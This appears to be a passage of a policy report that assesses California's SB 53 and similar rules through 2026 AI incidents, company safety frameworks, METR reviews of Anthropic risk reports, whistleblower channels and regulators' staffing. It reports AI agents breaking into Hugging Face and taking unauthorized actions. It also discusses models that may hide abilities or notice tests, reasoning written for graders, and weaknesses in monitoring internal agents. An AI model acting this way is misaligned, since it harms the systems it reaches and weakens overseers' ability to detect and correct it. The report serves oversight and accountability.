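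These investigations could cover what the METR and Redwood inquiry did not. A subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including any that show what managers knew in May and June, and the company cannot set the subpoena's scope. Because Bonta can sue under SB 53, his investigation could also test whether Cal OES was right about the threshold. The preservation requests matter because investigators may not know for months which documents they need.

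But an attorney general has to know about an incident before investigating it. The subpoena and the preservation requests followed public disclosures and produced none of the facts about the breach described above. They are better suited to finding out what a company did wrong than to discovering new incidents.

### Where the knowledge came from

No case in the table is known to have become public because of a reporting law. In half of the cases, the developer disclosed the break-in itself. Journalists had a part in disclosing four more, and a government tester reported the remaining one. OpenAI's report to the European AI Office concerned the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face had already made public.

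Some disclosures also led to others. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the first attack, OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its logs, and preparations for METR's investigation uncovered Anthropic's fourth incident. Cases became public fastest when someone was watching as they happened. Hugging Face and AISI both published within about a week of the events, while the German website case took about four months to become public and Anthropic's January incident took about eight.

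SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have made the companies' accounts more careful, and the possibility of questions from the state may have encouraged them to publish. There is no public evidence of either effect, and the companies had other reasons to be open, including the need to warn victims and the questions reporters were already asking.

The table includes only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often they happen. In July, KQED pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta and Google confirmed incidents within about two months. The growing number of cases also doesn't prove that models were becoming more dangerous, because companies had started looking for incidents they would previously have missed.

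Even the cases with known totals are hard to compare. Anthropic's first review found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and most of its cases came from one unusually reckless model. For most developers there is no total. If a company never searched its logs and its victims never noticed, its incidents would be missing from the table.

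## What have published safety frameworks and risk reports revealed?

Outsiders have learned far more from companies' published safety documents than from the incident-reporting channels. But no law required the most revealing of these documents, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. So far SB 53 has mainly made some of the companies' promises legally enforceable, and there is no publicly known penalty for breaking one.

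### What the rules added

Before SB 53, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities are, and Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, METR was already updating a comparison of what such policies had in common. Companies also published system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results.

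SB 53 mostly lets companies decide what to promise in their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice demands more. According to Kodama and Chen, its signatories must manage four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

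OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in this framework the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, assign it a tier from one to three for each, and apply safeguards to match. The four risks are the same as those in the EU Code. One of them, loss of control, is missing from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Regulation therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make a new promise about loss of control, a danger that its agents demonstrated at Hugging Face two months later.

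In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with nothing binding on internal use. He also objected that the third version of the RSP had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

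A binding law gives companies a reason to write two frameworks. Breaking a promise in the legal document can cost a company up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer would put the ambitious promises in the other one. OpenAI's case is more encouraging because the document it wrote with regulators in mind covers a risk that its older framework leaves out. But for both companies, readers now have to work out which document the state can enforce.

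### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a binding promise came five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it could help people do serious damage. The framework requires safeguards at that level to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

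OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy, but had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

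The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI explained its rule in February or changed it. Because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, OpenAI could probably have removed the requirement openly and released the same model without breaking the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

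OpenAI's explanation is hard to accept fully because the company offered it to justify a product it was releasing at the same time. If a company can decide what a safety rule means when the rule becomes inconvenient, the rule does not restrain it much. But OpenAI did put its interpretation in writing, and the drafters may have meant that all along. A court would need their internal records to find out.

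The episode shows that outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published promises. The Midas Project, which had no special access, compared OpenAI's framework with what the company published about the model and found an apparent mismatch. It could have done this without SB 53, because OpenAI had published the framework voluntarily. But the law made the mismatch a possible offense, so OpenAI had to defend its compliance as well as its reputation.

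The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex has since become public.

### The missing risk tiers

By September the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Its newer complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini looked at OpenAI's major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned a risk tier in any of the four categories.

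OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

This complaint looks stronger than the one in February. The tiers are absent from the system cards, which readers can confirm without interpreting a vague word. If the older framework doesn't cover loss of control, OpenAI's assessments under it can't substitute for the missing tiers in that area. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, which would leave the question of whether it also had to publish them. The Midas Project says it had committed to doing so.

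The possible penalty is small. Even if a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation, three releases with four categories each would make twelve violations, for a maximum of $12 million. SB 53 also ties the amount to severity, so the actual penalty would probably be lower.

In late September, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena is part of the state's investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models, including the attack on Hugging Face, and that the department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The state could use what it learns to enforce OpenAI's framework, but it has not said that it is investigating the missing tiers.

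### Risk reports that no law required

In each of its risk reports, Anthropic goes well beyond a system card and argues at length that the risk of catastrophe from all its relevant models is at a certain level. The first was a pilot, released in October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they were releasing it as practice for obligations the RSP might later impose. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

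Full reports, also issued under the RSP, followed in February and August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to that policy since the previous report. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments when a company releases a model, but not a regular public account of every model, including unreleased ones, so Anthropic published the August report voluntarily.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If a court treated the RSP as part of the company's legal framework, Anthropic might also have to keep its promise to publish risk reports. A court is less likely to do so because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework.

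Anthropic's August risk report covers February to July in 186 pages. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had previously missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of chats affected by what appears to be the same lapse.

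Some other admissions are more worrying for anyone relying on the company's safety tests. Anthropic had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. It had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Mowshowitz lists these in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* and notes that the company "did not have to disclose" some of what alarmed him.

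An incident report under SB 53 would probably have included none of this, since nobody was hurt and most of the mistakes were Anthropic's rather than a model's. The public learned of them because Anthropic had a policy of writing about its mistakes. A competitor could have made the same mistakes and met SB 53's publication requirements without disclosing them.

Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds. It used to call for extra precautions against novel weapons when a model could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now does so when a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to build such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The company may have good reasons for the change, but a reader who compared only the conclusions of successive reports, and not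 the thresholds, would miss it.

### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. In summary, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that its tests have missed, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have overlooked a severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. It also argues that if something did go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident about the safeguards in the worst case, where it calls success only "somewhat likely", so its argument depends a good deal on that case being as improbable as it thinks.

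METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

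Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low will stop applying as models become more capable.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which limits what an official can learn from the verdict. In an invented example, a company's methods always give a verdict of "low" when the risk is low, and give it 80% of the time when the risk is high. An official who starts at even odds and then reads "low" should still put the chance of high risk at 44%. Anthropic concedes part of the problem by listing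 among the report's limitations that its models may have hidden abilities and may notice tests more often than it believes.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

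Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help someone repeat it. But security redactions tend to remove bad news, since attackers look for weaknesses. Readers should therefore assume that the full evidence is somewhat worse than the public version suggests. SB 53 allows similar redactions in the documents it requires, so the same caution applies to them.

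### Does outside review make the reports better?

By March 2026, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and the company had revised some of them in response. That month, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR found the evidence clearly presented but the reasoning weak in several places. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers see five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen of their questions. Anthropic had already drafted a revision by the time the review appeared.

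The February risk report fared worse. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The company had judged what the models could do mainly from a survey of 16 staff. An official who read only Anthropic's conclusion could not have known how limited the evidence was.

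For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much greater access to check the same kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is obvious, so a disagreement about whether a model has crossed it is serious even when both sides agree that the risk is low.

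The public can see less of the evidence behind that review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. In October, METR had seen little evidence but could publish everything it wrote. When it saw much more in November, it had to ask readers to trust its conclusions. A government office that could read the full version would not have to choose between seeing more evidence and being able to publish everything, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand that version.

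### Are these only statements of intent?

Critics of SB 53 say it requires companies to describe their plans but not to show that they carried them out. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". On a four-level scale, it rates SB 53 "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five other principles, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. The analysis adds that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of the ten principles.

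Some of the low scores are of little use in judging SB 53 because the law is about catastrophic risk. It was not meant to settle who owns the copyright in training data, which is part of what the analysis means by data stewardship. The criticism about accountability is more important. SB 53 requires no independent audit, so in most cases a company is the only source of evidence on whether it has kept its promises.

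In principle, a company's stated intentions mean more when the state can fine it for abandoning them, but only if the promise is specific enough to break and someone outside the company can see the breach. The commitment on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex met neither condition, because its wording was disputed and only OpenAI could measure the model's autonomy. The case of the missing risk tiers comes much closer to meeting both. If the attorney general does not act on a complaint that clear, companies will have little reason to fear enforcement in harder cases.

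Enforcement could also discourage detailed promises, because a company that sees a rival fined for breaking one may make its own vaguer. SB 53 would allow this as long as the company's framework still covered the required subjects. The EU Code is less prone to this problem because it sets minimum standards for security and testing that a signatory cannot lower by rewriting its own policy.

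## What have the whistleblower channels brought to light?

Some broken promises are visible only to a company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers and violations to the authorities, which could give officials facts that a company left out of its own reports. It is too early to know how much officials have learned this way, and California does not have to publish figures until January 1, 2027. The best-known warnings from AI company insiders came out through social media, a magazine essay and the press.

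### Who may report what, and to whom

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

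Other employees have a narrower right under an older state law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 made that law more useful by creating new violations to report. Any employee can now tell the state that a frontier developer has failed to report a critical safety incident, or that a large frontier developer has ignored its own safety framework.

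Whistleblower channels let officials check a company's judgment about which incidents it must report. An OpenAI employee who thought the Hugging Face breach met the legal definition could have told the attorney general. The law would protect that employee if the belief was reasonable, even though Cal OES reached the opposite conclusion.

SB 53 gives less protection to someone who wants to warn of a danger before anything illegal happens. If one of the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board in May had wanted to alert the attorney general, the law would have protected the warning only if OpenAI was breaking the law or the employee reasonably saw a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach that followed fell far below that threshold.

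LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, and neither would the risk of a huge human-directed cyberattack. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

SB 53 also does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior, or outside evaluators such as METR. Even employees may be unsure whether the law covers them. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so staff elsewhere might have had to find out how much computing power their employer had used.

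### The internal channel and the ban on retaliation

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must give anyone who does so monthly updates on the investigation. They must also show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, except to anyone a report accuses. Quarterly reporting is too slow for an emergency like the Hugging Face breach, which came two weeks after an internal alert, but it would make it harder for directors to say later that nobody had told them about a persistent problem.

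According to LawAI, SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously, which may be easy if few people can use the channel. Employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, which is a stricter standard. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

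The law helps employees most once they get to court. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

This matters because an employer's motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. SB 53's rule on proof might not help in a case like hers, because child-safety concerns would usually fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

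California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. LawAI thinks the threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine, because an employee could also win damages. An article in Tech Policy Press, however, criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive litigation.

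### How the final amendments narrowed the protection

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press report. The final amendment limited the new protection to employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns", which may explain this change too.

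Employees outside the covered group can still report violations under the older law, and LawAI expects that most people whose work relates to AI safety count as covered, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection that remained. LawAI also sees an advantage in the narrower definition, because the people responsible for critical incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. But contractors and board members lost their protection, and a researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not know whether they are covered until a court decides.

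Senator Wiener called it a mistake that his law did not cover OpenAI's breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). His criticism concerns which incidents companies must report and does not answer the complaint about whistleblowers.

### Whistleblowers in Europe and Congress

The European AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report suspected violations of the AI Act and answer officials' questions anonymously. The EU's general whistleblower law began to protect people who make such reports only on August 2, 2026, after most of that summer's break-ins. The law covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, whistleblowers' family members, while SB 53 protects neither. However, a European law may not much help an engineer in San Francisco.

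The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety rarely fit them. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, so the federal bill would protect warnings about much smaller dangers.

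In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, this time covering contractors too. The amendment had not come to a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so journalists cannot use such requests to find out how many reports the attorney general has received. The attorney general's first yearly report to the legislature and governor needs to include only anonymized, aggregated information.

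Even a complete yearly report could miss much of what employees disclose. It only has to include covered employees' reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so it could leave out a warning sent only to a federal agency, a problem that a manager fixed, and probably a complaint from an employee outside the covered group. The attorney general must also remove anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which could be most of the useful detail.

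A low number of employee reports could be hard to interpret. The channel could be useful even if nobody used it, because a company has more reason to report an incident if it knows its staff can safely do so first. But staff might also stay silent because they don't trust the channel. Legislators would learn more if the attorney general also told them how many employee reports concerned incidents the company had not reported, and how many led to an investigation.

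Even an alarming report may not lead to an investigation, because the official who receives it might be unable to act on it. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### What insiders have revealed in public

The clearest new fact came from the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which revealed that the company had been making departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down in the face of media coverage and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

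That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about such agreements. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly fixes this by banning contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But it does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, so it alone might not have released Kokotajlo from a promise never to criticize OpenAI publicly.

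Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 reached far more people but revealed less. Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counted 169 million views within five days. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported Coxon's claim that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. That was a factual claim about private conversations, but he described no hidden accident or broken rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that industry leaders had already spoken publicly about the possibility of extinction.

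Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that in his opinion the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. He also disclosed that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials could use this more specific disclosure when they read the company's assurances about future models.

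SB 53's whistleblower rules did not cover these statements, because Coxon and Hubinger made them to the public. Coxon had already resigned, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had to rely on the company's tolerance.

Coxon's post seems to have affected Congress anyway. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating. This complicates the argument that modest laws matter because they produce new information, since a credible insider may move politicians mainly by repeating, at the right moment, something they could already have known.

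David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to expose a misleading safety report. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI's practice of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). His example was the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already described in detail. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

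Robinson's essay therefore seems to have contributed mainly an experienced insider's judgment. This is useful because outsiders cannot easily see whether staff have time to be careful, but an official would find it hard to verify or enforce. SB 53 did not explicitly protect the essay. Robinson was probably a covered employee, though, so the law would have protected him if he had taken evidence of a violation to the attorney general. The public might never learn of a report made that way.

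#### The three dismissed researchers

Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three, all safety researchers, had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

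Whether SB 53 protects the researchers depends on which account is right. The law does not list outside safety groups as recipients, so it would not protect an employee who gave one confidential documents, even if they revealed a grave danger. But if the researchers lost their jobs for telling managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation, they may have a claim. If they showed that their warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

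*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is close to true for evidence that exists only inside a company, but slightly too strong overall, because Hugging Face, AISI and reporters helped reveal several of the 2026 break-ins. Employees who want SB 53's protection when they take internal evidence outside the company must give it to the attorney general or a federal authority, even if an outside safety group would understand it better.

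## Have the rules built expertise inside government?

Evidence from a company or a whistleblower is useful only if the officials who receive it can understand it. This is the third step of the learning argument. The European Union has hired a technical team for this work. California's governor asked for two posts, and New York was still advertising for managers in August 2026. Governments have shown the most skill in their AI testing institutes, which examine models mostly by agreement with the companies.

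### California's two posts

Governor Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for California's Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Those two positions are about 0.1% of the agency's 1,914. The agenda describes the work as setting up ways to receive incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. It does not mention analyzing them.

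Legislators passed SB 53 without an estimate of what Cal OES would need, because late amendments kept the agency's costs out of the fiscal analysis. The committee had not yet approved the money in March, two months after the law took effect.

The governor proposed more for the state Department of Justice, which would get eight positions and $2.2 million to carry out the law. The department can also demand documents, as it did when it subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California may therefore build more expertise among the lawyers who investigate violations than among the people who read the reports. Those lawyers could learn a great deal about one company but would be less likely to notice a pattern across several.

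Cal OES can also draw on its cybersecurity center, which runs the reporting portal and already employs people who deal with hacking. But the center has had trouble with its ordinary work. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) describes progress on ten gaps in the center's abilities, including its capacity to respond to incidents. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director, told the August 2026 hearing that the center was still setting up procedures for handling reports of extreme AI risk, according to CalMatters.

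Snow did know a good deal about the break-ins. He told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, 16 days before OpenAI published its full account of the missed warnings. He may have learned this from the company's earlier updates or from the press. If he learned it from his office's talks with OpenAI, the state got the information through informal contact rather than through SB 53.

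The legislators at the hearing had a less reliable guide to the law, the California Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It said that companies must report incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out deception, the only category that could have covered the Hugging Face breach. A legislator who relied on the paper would have thought the law clearly didn't require the breach to be reported, when this was debatable.

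### Lessons from disasters

Cal OES has been slow to publish lessons from the emergencies it knows best. State law requires it to write an "after-action" report, with conclusions and recommendations, on each disaster for which the governor declares an emergency. In 2026, 23 of these reports were unfinished, some dating from 2017, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2475* (2026), an analysis of a bill that would tighten the deadlines.

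The law requires a report within 180 days "after each declared disaster". Cal OES counts the 180 days from the official end of the state of emergency, which may come more than a decade after it began. On that reading, some of the 23 reports may not be overdue, since emergencies often stay open for good reasons, such as keeping federal funding. But local emergency managers can wait years for lessons they could have used in the next fire.

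Cal OES cannot postpone its yearly AI report in this way, because SB 53 makes it due on January 1, but the law sets no deadline for analyzing an individual AI incident. The backlog may also have more to do with staffing than with reluctance. The Assembly's analysts estimated that the changes to disaster reporting would require eight more people and about $2.2 million a year, more than three times what the governor proposed for SB 53's reports.

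### Who has changed jobs

Specialists have moved both into and out of government. According to the author notes of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the people behind the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 included Cuéllar, who went to Anthropic, adviser Dean Ball, who went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, who joined Cal OES. One specialist could make a large difference in such a small operation, though the notes do not give Chen's role.

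Both companies sent former cyber defenders to the August hearing. John Lindsay of OpenAI said he had spent "the best part of a decade" protecting Britain from cyberattacks for its government. Kyla Guru of Anthropic had worked at CISA, the American agency whose cyber reporting rule is still unfinished. Their experience probably helps the companies understand what officials need. But legislators were also learning about the break-ins from AI company employees whom governments had helped train.

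These few careers show that a state agency has to compete with frontier developers for the same small group of people, and it will rarely be able to match the developers' pay. But a few careers are not enough to tell whether governments are gaining or losing expertise overall.

### New York and Illinois

New York has set out to hire a more specialized team. In August 2026 its Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, advertised two senior jobs in the office that will carry out the RAISE Act. The first advertisement, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), offered between $127,507 and $160,911 a year and asked for ten years of relevant experience, including three in roles involving AI. The assistant director would manage AI experts, review companies' reports, brief senior officials and recommend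 policy.

The second job posting, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), was for someone to run the office's computer systems, staffing and contractors. New York was therefore planning for both a system to receive reports and people who could interpret them.

The terms may put off some of the best candidates. The department does not sponsor work visas, which rules out many AI researchers. The policy job is temporary, though the operations job is permanent. Applications closed on September 17, three and a half months before companies must begin reporting, so the new managers will have little time to build a team. The advertisements describe the kind of person the state wanted but don't show whether it found one.

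Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. These may reduce the state's need for its own specialists, but its officials will not learn from them how to judge the auditors' work. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states are taking on AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies and large employers usually have.

### Europe's technical team

The European AI Office is the best evidence that a rule can build expertise, because the EU created it to carry out the AI Act. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a slightly lower count of 36 people in July 2026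 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

Early recruits to the EU AI Office's safety unit included Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office then had about 125 staff but had still not found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

Critics say the team is too small for its job. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several parties warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit.

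Unlike Cal OES, the office can make companies answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, have its own staff or outside experts evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within about ten weeks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews story, reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that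 month.

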